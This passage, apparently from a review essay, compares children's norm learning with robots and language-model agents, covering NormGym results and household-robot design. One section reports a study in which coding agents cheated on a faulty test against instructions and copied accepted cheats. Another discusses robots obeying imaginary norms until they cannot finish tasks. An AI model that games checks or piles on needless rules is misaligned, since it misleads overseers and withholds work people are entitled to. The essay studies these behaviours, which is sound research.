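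Scobee and Sastry recognise that if any combination of prohibitions is possible and all are equally likely beforehand, the best explanation of a demonstration is always that everything the demonstrator didn't do is forbidden. Xu and Tenenbaum described the same difficulty for a learner who gives every possible meaning of a word the same prior. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also starts from Scobee and Sastry's formulation, including its uniform prior.

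To avoid forbidding everything, Scobee and Sastry add prohibitions one at a time and stop when the next one improves the fit too little. With the threshold they preferred for their own 9-by-9 grid, the method would still forbid the back-middle tile in this kitchen, so it would learn one plausible norm and one spurious norm from a single walk. In their experiments, too, the share of false prohibitions was higher with fewer demonstrations. The method also missed a real prohibition on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the goal would have moved that way even if it were allowed.

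Even the front-middle tile might be avoided because it is wet or loose, not because of a norm. Scobee and Sastry use "constraint" for anything prohibited or impossible, so a speed limit and a weak engine are both constraints. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the method to uncertain outcomes and estimate how much risk the demonstrator tolerates. That should help with someone who avoids a tile because she might slip. But neither version distinguishes what she must not do from what she can't do, or addresses whether a guest would also have to take the long way round.

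The original method also assumes that demonstrators never break a rule, whereas a three-year-old who tells Max that he is playing wrongly evidently thinks that rules can be broken.

### Learning skills and preferences from a demonstration

More recent robots can do a lot with one or a few demonstrations, but they usually learn how to do a task rather than a norm. *TReF-6* (2025) infers which frames of reference matter in a single demonstration, so that a robot can repeat the skill in a new arrangement. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses a few demonstrations to infer a short program that describes what the demonstrator intended, which the robot then applies to a new scene. These methods address part of the cup problem by helping a robot decide which features of a movement to keep. However, they treat the demonstration as showing what one person wants done, and don't assess whether anyone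 else would be wrong to do otherwise.

Other robots learn people's preferences. *PARAssist* (2026) describes one that passively watched someone do their share of making a pizza and worked out the order in which they liked to do the steps. In another system, a language model inferred general rules for tidying a home from written examples. A third system turned visual demonstrations of arranging objects into text, then asked the user questions to find out how far the preference went, since the demonstrations alone left that unclear.

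*StARS* (2026) comes closer to norms, because it concerns whether a robot's action is socially appropriate. Its system learns from the judgements of many annotators, using the kind of method that recommends products to people with similar tastes. At a crowded party, one guest may expect a robot to serve drinks while another may find this distracting or risky, and the system can adapt to each of them. But a norm also applies to people who would prefer something else, so the robot wouldn't learn which guest has grounds for complaint by adapting to each one's taste.

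### NormGym

Language models are trained on text that describes many norms, so a model that is quiet in a library may have learned this from the text rather than from the people there. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore invented 50 arbitrary norms that a model couldn't have learned in advance and tested whether it could learn them from a community.

The community is a small grid that represents a place such as a café. It contains six to ten agents with shirts in three colours, and all but the newcomer follow scripts. The newcomer has a simple task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The norms fall into four families:

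- Twelve concern access. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- Eleven concern procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
- Sixteen concern coordination, and require queues to take a certain shape, such as a zigzag.
- Eleven concern allocation. For example, agents in orange shirts must sit at the top left.

An agent can break a norm, but a red X visible to everyone then marks the offender for one turn. If the newcomer breaks a norm, it also loses 20 points, twice what it earns for reaching a goal. During the learning phase, at least one scripted agent ignores the norm so that there are violations to observe.

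The newcomer has 200 turns to learn. On each turn, the model receives a picture and a description of the scene, chooses a move, and records its current guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. It can look back at the last ten turns and up to five earlier ones on which it was sanctioned. Li and colleagues then freeze its final belief and test it in six new episodes, three in the same café and three in a different place. In each test, the shortest route breaks the norm. The main measure is joint success, the share of episodes in which the newcomer finishes its task without any violations.

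| Newcomer | Joint success, same place | Joint success, new place | Task completion, same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human attempts | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

The models could nearly always do the tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol knew the norm, it could usually comply as well, so its main difficulty was finding out what the norm was. The norms the models learned mostly carried over to a new place. The smaller open models hardly ever succeeded, with joint success of at most 3.3% in the café.

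The human figure of 88% is a weaker benchmark than it looks because Li and colleagues counted only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people attempted each one. The researchers wanted to check that people could solve the tasks, not to measure how well people usually do, and the average could be much lower.

Difficulty also varied by norm family. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 69.4% of episodes with access norms but only 30.3% with allocation norms, where it had to keep track of shirt colours or who was already sitting down. GPT-5.6 Sol matched it on access norms but succeeded in only 20.8% of episodes with queue norms, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 5. These differences suggest that a model's ability to learn norms still depends on the kind of norm, rather than being one general ability.

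Li and colleagues also trained agents from scratch by trial and error, with a million steps of practice for each norm. The better version reached 12.7% joint success in the café. Without penalties, these agents learned to complete nearly every task there, but with penalties they waited on more than half of their turns and never moved in about a fifth of the episodes. Agents can reliably avoid breaking a norm by standing still, so the main measure also requires them to finish their task.

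These scores describe the particular models that Li and colleagues tested, and later ones may do better.

### Learning from being told off

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge how close each written belief was to the real norm. The stronger models improved quickly over the first 50 turns and then largely stopped improving, although they kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied.

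In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to stay more than six tiles away from anyone with a different shirt colour. Over the next 56 turns, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and nobody sanctioned them. The model kept its belief until it received a sanction itself.

Some of the difference between learning from violations and learning from compliance is reasonable. Malle and colleagues pointed out that compliance with a prohibition generally provides little information. If a norm forbids entering one corner of a café, seeing an agent walk somewhere else reveals little about the norm. Compliant moves also far outnumber violations, so even a tiny improvement after each could add up. Without a comparison to an ideal learner, the averages don't show how much the models should have learned. But this doesn't justify the result for the 173 moves, because each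 was direct evidence against a rule the model had already written out, and together they should have been overwhelming evidence.

Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations. People's reports of how they learned something aren't always accurate, but a newcomer to a workplace would hope to learn this way. Malle and colleagues had argued in 2019 that robots shouldn't learn what is appropriate by experimenting on the people around them. The NormGym agents did much of their learning through this kind of experimentation.

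Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They taught it to pick the right norm from a list, to choose a permitted move, to judge whether another agent's move was a violation, or to do both of the last two. Accuracy on these exercises rose considerably. For example, accuracy at judging violations of held-out norms rose from 53.4% to 79.9%, where guessing would give 50%. In the full test, however, joint success stayed at zero after training on judgement alone, and reached at most 13.7%, after training on both moves and judgements.

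The trained models still learned almost nothing from what happened to other agents. A model can evidently get better at recognising violations when asked about them, yet not use this ability to work out a norm over 200 turns. Training might help a larger model more, since this one had no success before training.

### Telling norms from habits

A newcomer could comply with a norm without identifying it, by copying everything everyone else does. To test for this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had performed perfectly and gave all the scripted agents an extra habit, such as always using the same exit or pausing after every move. No one was ever sanctioned for not following the habit.

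GPT-5.6 Sol remained perfect on six of the eight norms, but its performance fell on the two that forbade a particular door. It never named the irrelevant habit as the norm, but in one of these two cases it inferred rules about queueing and giving way from the other agents' habit of pausing. The test covered only norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already learned perfectly, and the model might do worse on norms it has not fully learned.

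The models also inferred many norms that didn't exist. Li and colleagues split each final belief into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Of Claude Opus 5's rules, 43% were spurious, meaning that neither the norm nor the instructions implied them, and another 29% repeated the instructions. In one case, the model correctly described how agents queued, but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. GPT-5.6 Sol produced fewer rules, of which 34% were at least partly correct.

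Claude Opus 5 therefore had the best compliance record but also held many spurious norms. An unnecessary rule doesn't reduce joint success if the agent can still finish its task, so the main score doesn't show this kind of mistake.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found much more indiscriminate copying. They had language models discuss difficult exam questions in a group. The established members followed an arbitrary writing norm, such as including a certain symbol or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". If a newcomer didn't follow the norm, the others replied only "No response" instead of sharing their reasoning, and the newcomer had to work out why.

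Newcomers that could only look back at earlier discussions mostly failed to follow the group's norm, even when the model was a version of Claude Sonnet. They did better with an added component that rewrote their messages to fit the norm. With the strongest model in this component, Gemma 4 31B, newcomers followed the norm about 69% of the time, compared with about 35% with two smaller models. Norms that required inserting a symbol were fairly easy to follow, but those that required using a word an exact number of times were very hard.

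Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members quirks that the group didn't enforce. The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more it also copied the quirks. In one example, the norm required a single symbol, but the newcomer described the rule as also requiring another symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Components designed to focus on which messages the group had rejected reduced the copying somewhat but didn't eliminate it.

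A newcomer loses little by copying a quirk, and a message that includes every possible requirement will include the right one. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited messages to 200 words and introduced quirks that use many words, such as opening with a sonnet. A selective learner should have dropped these first, but nearly all the newcomers did much worse on both the norm and the exam questions. With Gemma 4 31B, both scores fell by more than half.

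Wynn and colleagues contrast this with the experiment by Keupp and others in which children copied a useless step less often when it destroyed something valuable. The comparison is fair but limited, because the children had to weigh one step against an obvious loss, while the newcomers had to find the norm among several quirks. A newcomer that didn't know which quirk had led to a reply took a risk by dropping any of them.

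The two studies, which share some authors, seem to disagree about whether language models confuse habits with norms. This is probably partly because they used different models. *NormGym* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, while Wynn and colleagues mostly used much smaller models. The feedback also differed. In *NormGym*, a red X appears immediately after an offending move, whoever makes it. In Wynn and colleagues' discussions, a newcomer learns only that something was missing from its own message. Many human communities are more like the second case, since people often respond to a breach with silence.

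### How far the comparison with children goes

Three-year-olds infer a norm from one act that nobody praises or punishes. The NormGym agents had hundreds of acts to learn from but improved mainly when they were sanctioned themselves. The experiments measured different things, so these results don't show that children are far better at learning norms.

| | Snail shell | NormGym | Group discussions |
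|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One act by one adult | 200 turns in a community, with visible sanctions | Earlier discussions, with refusals to reply |
| Actual norm | None | One | One |
| Measure of learning | Protest against a puppet | Compliance while finishing a task | Compliance in writing |

The most important difference is that there was no norm about the snail shell, so Li and colleagues would count the children's protests as mistakes. The experiment with the children shows how readily they suspect a norm, but not how well they find the right one among many. Claude Opus 5's spurious rules are therefore closer to the children's behaviour than its success rate is. However, the model had to write down a belief about the norm on every turn, whereas the children suspected one without being prompted.

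Protest and compliance also don't always occur together, as the tea-party study showed. The NormGym newcomers had no way to object to anyone. The closest thing to a protest was the training exercise in which a model judged another agent's move, but it did so in response to a question.

The results on sanctions are easier to compare. The children in *From imitation to implementation* enforced a norm just as much after seeing an adult correct someone else as after being corrected themselves. The NormGym agents learned less from watching someone else's violation than from their own. Although the tasks were very different, this is better evidence that the agents lack something young children have.

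For a direct comparison, researchers could show a model a video of someone deliberately doing something pointless with a few unfamiliar objects, then show someone else using them differently, and see whether the model comments unprompted. A second version would make the first act look like an accident. The objects and actions would have to be new, because the models' training data probably includes descriptions of the snail shell.

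## The costs of inferring norms that do not exist

A three-year-old who objects to the way a puppet handles a snail shell does little harm if she is wrong. A robot that infers norms as readily could do more harm, depending on the kind of mistake it makes and whether it only follows the supposed norm or also demands that others do.

### Four mistakes in one household

Suppose a robot has spent a week with the family whose cupboard has two shelves.

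- It could infer a norm where there is none. The woman puts her cup on the left-hand shelf out of habit. When that shelf is full, the robot leaves clean cups on the worktop, although the right-hand shelf is empty.
- It could give a real norm too wide a scope. The parents make their children ask before taking a biscuit, and the robot won't pass the tin to their grandmother until she has asked too.
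- It could read a permission as a duty. The father says that the robot may open the window while someone is cooking, and it opens the window at every meal in January.
- It could take a bad habit for something allowed. The teenage son leaves wet towels on the bathroom floor, nobody complains while the robot is there, and the robot starts leaving towels on the floor as well.

Copying the son makes the robot laxer than the family wants, while the other mistakes make it stricter. This complicates the design, because a robot that easily gives up its guesses about norms may also give up norms that people really hold.

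### When to obey a suspected norm

A robot often has to act before it knows whether a norm exists. Let *p* be the probability that the norm exists and applies to the robot, *c* the cost of following it needlessly, and *v* the cost of breaking it if it is real. Following the norm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, and ignoring it has an expected cost of *pv*. Following it is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*c* is less than *pv*, which rearranges to:

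*p* > *c* / (*c* + *v*)

If needless compliance has a loss of 1 and a violation has a loss of 10, the threshold for compliance is 1/11, or about 0.09. These losses are invented, but many household norms probably have a similar ratio, since reaching for a different shelf takes a second and annoying the family is worse. In the earlier snail shell calculation, a single deliberate act raised the probability of a norm from 0.02 to 0.16. That would be enough for a cautious robot to obey a norm it had previously thought very unlikely.

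Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built a similar trade-off into the rewards of their orchard agents, subtracting the penalty for a violation multiplied by the probability that the norm exists. To simplify planning, though, their learner obeyed only norms it considered at least 95% likely. By the formula above, that threshold makes sense only if needless compliance is 19 times as bad as a violation. Even so, most of the norms the learner acquired were false, and a threshold of 0.09 would have let in many more.

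Each decision to obey a suspected norm may be sensible by itself, but together these decisions can stop the robot from working. Suppose the robot can clear the table in 20 ways, which differ in the route, the order and where things end up. Suppose also that each suspected norm has a 10% chance of ruling out any particular way, independently of the others.

| Suspected norms the robot obeys | Chance that they rule out all 20 ways |
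|---|---|
| 10 | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 30 | 42% |
| 40 | 74% |
| 50 | 90% |

If each of 30 guesses has a 10% chance of being right, about three of the norms are real. Those three alone would leave about 15 of the 20 ways open, so imaginary norms impose most of the robot's restrictions.

The formula fails here because it assumes the robot always loses the same amount by complying. Obeying one more suspected norm loses little while the robot has other ways to do the job, but if that norm rules out the last way, the robot can't do the job at all. The robot should compare complete plans instead. In this example, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 20 ways breaks no more than one of the 30 suspected norms. Breaking one has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10, or 1. If a clear table is worth more than that to the family, the robot should clear it.

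### When to correct someone else

Suppose a deserved rebuke brings a benefit of 1, because the person stops breaking the norm, and a wrongful one does harm of 5, because it is insulting and makes people trust the robot less. If *p* is the probability that the rebuke is deserved, it is worthwhile when *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 5, so *p* has to exceed 5/6, or about 0.83.

A person deserves a rebuke only if the norm exists, it applies to her, and she broke it without a good excuse. A robot that is 90% sure of each condition, and treats them as independent, is only 73% sure that she deserves a rebuke, so it should say nothing.

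A robot therefore needs separate thresholds for obeying a norm and for correcting people who break it. With these costs, if it thinks there is a 50% chance that cups have to go on the left, it should put them there itself but not comment when somebody else doesn't.

Children often copy an action and correct others on the same evidence, as they did with the snail shell, but the tea-party study showed that the two don't always go together. A low threshold for protest may suit a child's situation. If wrongly correcting a puppet carries a penalty of 0.2 instead of 5, the threshold falls to about 0.17.

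### Why the bias may suit children better than robots

Schmidt and Rakoczy suggest, as an untested possibility, that promiscuous normativity may help children quickly acquire the huge variety of practices and knowledge in their culture. This is plausible because a child who waited for proof of every norm would learn slowly. But guessing early is a good strategy only if wrong guesses do little harm and other people eventually correct them.

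A robot that joins a household also has a lot to learn, but it may arrive with written instructions and general knowledge of norms from its training, and it can ask questions from the first day. Most of what is left to learn is specific to that household, such as which shelf the cups go on. Learning quickly is still useful, but the robot has less to gain from guessing than a three-year-old does.

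A robot's mistakes may also do more harm than a child's, because adults may rely on it for important work they wouldn't give a three-year-old, such as bringing medicine or helping someone who has fallen. Suppose nobody opens a closed bedroom door all week, and the robot infers that opening it is forbidden. If the robot then hears a man fall behind the door, obeying a norm that doesn't exist could do 1,000 units of harm instead of 1. If the harm from violating a real norm is still 10, the robot should stay outside only if it is more than 99% sure that the norm exists.

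Adults correct children mainly when they notice something wrong. Obeying a rule that doesn't exist is hard to notice because it looks like good behaviour. If a robot wrongly infers that cups must not go on the right-hand shelf, the family may never find out that it avoids the shelf, and the robot will never learn that nobody minds, because it never puts a cup there. Children have this problem too, but they spend years among people who do things differently and talk about it, which gives them chances to discover the mistake.

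A child's mistake usually stays with her and perhaps a few friends, whereas a manufacturer could copy one robot's norms to thousands of others. The robots could then mistake each other's behaviour for independent evidence. Suppose a robot watches the woman put away one cup and reaches a probability of 0.16, as in the snail shell calculation. If it then sees two other robots use the left-hand shelf and treats each as new evidence that multiplies the odds by nine, it reaches 0.94, which is enough for it to start correcting people. But if the other two learned the norm from the first robot's report, their behaviour adds no evidence, and the probability should still be 0.16.

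A built-in dislike of violations could make such a norm persist among robots even when the norm did no good. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think this is probably why their orchard agents settled on useless norms.

Robots could also turn advice into rules as they pass it on to each other. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* reports experiments in which people taught each other in chains. The first generation learned that an action such as eating poisonous berries was inadvisable, but not that it was forbidden. By the fourth generation, participants inferred that the action was forbidden and punishable. Teachers had increasingly passed on commands such as "Don't eat the purple berries!" without the reason, and learners tended to take such commands as a sign of a rule. The participants were human, but robots that exchanged only short instructions could make the same mistake. For example, if one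 robot shortened "The left shelf is easier to reach" to "Use the left shelf", the next could treat the advice as a duty.

### The case for arbitrary rules

Building a robot that ignored every norm without an obvious purpose would be an overreaction. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if following it brings nobody else a direct material benefit, as with dress codes. It argues that such rules can be valuable to a group, and that an AI system has to learn them.

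One example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers over a grill, which seems unnecessary, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine hunting trips, they took 402 and used nine. A machine that learned only what makes an arrow fly would leave out much of this. The others mock the one man who makes his arrows differently, with very long shafts and bright feathers, so the practices are norms and not just habits.

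Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents, only some of whom punish violations, to show how silly rules might be useful. When an important rule is at stake, the potential victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise, so agents benefit on average from belonging to the group only if more than half of its members are punishers. When a silly rule is at stake, the potential victim gains and loses nothing, but everyone involved still sees whether the bystander is a punisher. Silly rules therefore let members find out at little risk whether the group still enforces its rules.

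In one scenario, 60% of the agents were punishers, but the members had become unsure of this. When 90% of interactions concerned silly rules and signalling a willingness to punish lowered agents' payoffs only slightly, about three-quarters of the groups survived for 250 time steps, with around 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. In another scenario, only 40% of the agents were punishers, so agents were better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

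When members already had a good idea of how many punishers there were, silly rules only lowered payoffs. If 95% of interactions concern silly rules, one in 20 is important. A punisher who loses 0.02 per signal loses 0.4 over 20 interactions, while the potential victim in the important one gains only 0.2 on average. At 0.02 per signal, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found a different benefit. Eight agents at a time moved around a simulated world and ate berries worth four points each. One kind of berry was poisonous and, after 100 steps, cut the value of later berries to one point. The agents learned by trial and error. Without rules, they never learned to avoid the poison, because too much happened between eating a poisonous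 berry and its effect.

In a second version, an agent that ate the poisonous berry looked a different colour to the other agents. An agent could punish any other, losing 20 points itself and taking 35 from its target. If the target had changed colour, the punisher gained 15 points instead. The agents now learned to avoid the poison. A third version added the same taboo on a harmless berry, and the agents learned to avoid the poison faster.

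The extra taboo gave the agents more practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skills whatever the offender has eaten, but agents have to learn to avoid each kind of taboo berry separately. Once the agents punished reliably, each could more easily learn which berries to leave alone. Köster and colleagues also tested agents one at a time in an empty room with either a single berry or another agent. Those from the world with two taboos were quicker to punish an offender and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry.

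The benefit was temporary. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten stages, groups with the silly rule earned significantly more than groups without it in the fourth, fifth and sixth. Only the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for testing all ten. A robot that already knows how to correct people politely would have little need to practice on a silly rule.

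With these payoffs, an agent can also set its enforcement threshold too low. If it counts only its own points, it should punish when it is more than 57% sure that the target is an offender, because it loses 20 points if it is wrong and gains 15 if it is right. If it also counts the 35 points that an innocent target would lose, the threshold rises to 79%. Designers of a household robot should likewise count the harm a wrongful rebuke does to the person who receives it.

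Neither simulation is a reason for a robot to invent norms. The taboo that Köster and colleagues call "spurious" protects nobody, but the community enforces it, so it is a conventional norm, unlike the supposed rule about the left-hand shelf. In both simulations, the researchers fixed the rules in advance, so the agents couldn't invent any.

The studies suggest that a robot should learn arbitrary norms but distinguish them from important ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system without this distinction would expect important rules to vary from place to place as much as dress codes do. It would also relax all its rules equally when it couldn't follow every one. A robot short of time, for example, should skip turning cup handles to the right but still keep knives out of a toddler's reach.

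It is unclear whether robots should help enforce silly rules. If robots ignore violations of these rules, people may get less information about whether others still care about the group's rules. But a robot that objected to every violation would not provide that information either, because its objections would show only how its designers had built it.

### When a violation looks like permission

Language-model agents can also learn from each other to disregard a rule they know. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade them to write code specially for the test and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

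Other agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating code labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison may overstate the influence of the example, because the cheats came from live teammates and some problems may have led to more cheating than others. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and this sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A later experiment is stronger evidence because Vaid controlled what the record contained. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the same model and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

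The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission, much as the robot did when nobody complained about the towels. When the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which is still high for behaviour recorded as punished. Vaid points out that the record also showed agents a method that worked, so permission isn't the only explanation.

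Objections were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of other agents.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70% versus 32%), but the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Not all models have this weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

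### Could people pick up a robot's norms?

A spurious norm would do more damage if people learned it from the robot. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated Solomon Asch's experiment on group pressure with small humanoid robots. Participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. In 12 of 18 rounds, three robots gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant answered.

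When the robots gave wrong answers, the 43 children, aged seven to nine, made more mistakes than they did alone, and 74% of those mistakes matched the robots' answers. The children did no worse in the rounds where the robots were right, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. Adults gave in to a group of people but not to the robots.

The experiment did not test how children responded to other children, so it can't show whether robots are more or less persuasive than peers. Vollmer and colleagues also consider that the children may have deferred to the adult who brought the robots. If so, children might defer to a household robot for the same reason, since their parents would have chosen it.

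Later results are mixed. According to the research summary in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, children under ten tend to conform to robots, while adults have resisted in many studies. But *Asch Meets HRI* (2023) describes a follow-up in which adults also tended to conform. The review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* reports that toddlers imitate robots, but less often than they imitate people.

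Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues (2025), in *Who will you imitate?*, found more resistance among 72 children aged nine to 14. Groups of four played a musical game in which a robot led the gestures. The robot made some gestures oddly, such as tilting its outstretched arms like a glider when the children were flapping theirs to "fly". The children mostly ignored the odd versions and copied each other. They were more likely to follow the robot if the children who tended to move first did so. These children were older than Vollmer and colleagues' participants and faced one robot instead of three. They also already had a usual way to make each gesture, unlike a child who has never seen anyone put away a cup.

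None of these studies tested whether children treat a robot's way of doing something as a norm and demand it of others. The snail shell experiment makes this a reasonable worry, since one deliberate act by a stranger was enough for children to infer a norm. The worry remains even if Heyes is right in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that early enforcement rests largely on a preference for the familiar, because a robot that did the same thing every day would make its way familiar. A child might then tell her father that cups don't go on the right, and the robot could take her objection as confirmation of a norm it had started.

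### Design measures

The following measures are inferences from the studies and calculations above, and nobody has tested them together in a household robot.

To limit the damage from norms that don't exist, a robot should treat each inferred norm as provisional. It would store the norm's probability, the observation behind it, and whether the evidence suggests a duty or only a permission. While the norm is provisional, the robot may follow it where this causes little inconvenience, but it shouldn't correct anyone. It can also ask whether the norm exists. Suppose needless compliance causes 1 unit of inconvenience. Obeying a norm with a probability of 0.2 then causes 0.8 units of needless inconvenience on average each time, so a question that causes the family 2 units is worth asking if the norm would apply at least three times. When robots share what they have learned, they should pass on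 the original observation and its source, so that others don't count the same act twice or turn advice into a duty.

A robot is less likely to apply a real norm too widely if it assumes a narrow scope by default. Three-year-olds seem to start with broad norms, but a robot could begin by applying a norm only to the house and kind of object in the demonstration, and to the people it has seen follow the norm. It would also have to include itself, or it would learn nothing about how it should act. It would sometimes miss a norm that does apply to guests, but that is usually a smaller problem than lecturing them about one that doesn't, and the family can widen the scope in one sentence.

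The robot's confidence in a norm should also decay without confirmation, because nobody is likely to notice and correct needless obedience. If the robot multiplied the odds of a norm by nine after watching the woman once, and later reduces that factor to three, the probability falls from 0.16 to 0.06, below the threshold for obeying. The robot's own compliance must not count as confirmation. The decay should depend on how many occasions could have confirmed the norm but didn't, rather than on elapsed time, since a norm about Christmas dinner can't be confirmed in June. Confidence shouldn't decay for norms that people have stated or that prevent serious harm.

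A robot can unlearn spurious norms, and permissions it has mistaken for duties, by counting uncorrected deviations as evidence against a norm. Suppose someone objects to half of all violations when a norm exists. Each time a person puts a cup on the right-hand shelf in front of the family and nobody objects, the odds that cups must go on the left fall by half. After five such events, a probability of 0.69 drops to 0.07. A rule of this kind would have helped GPT-5.6 Sol in Li and colleagues' NormGym, where it kept a false norm through 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it.

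The same rule could make the robot copy bad habits, because people also let some cheating go uncorrected. The robot should therefore treat silence as evidence against a norm only when someone who cares about the norm saw what happened and had a chance to object. An automatic check that passes a piece of work doesn't meet this condition. Silence should also count only against norms that the robot has inferred for itself. If the parents have asked their son to pick up his towels, the robot shouldn't conclude that towels may stay on the floor, no matter how many mornings nobody complains about them.
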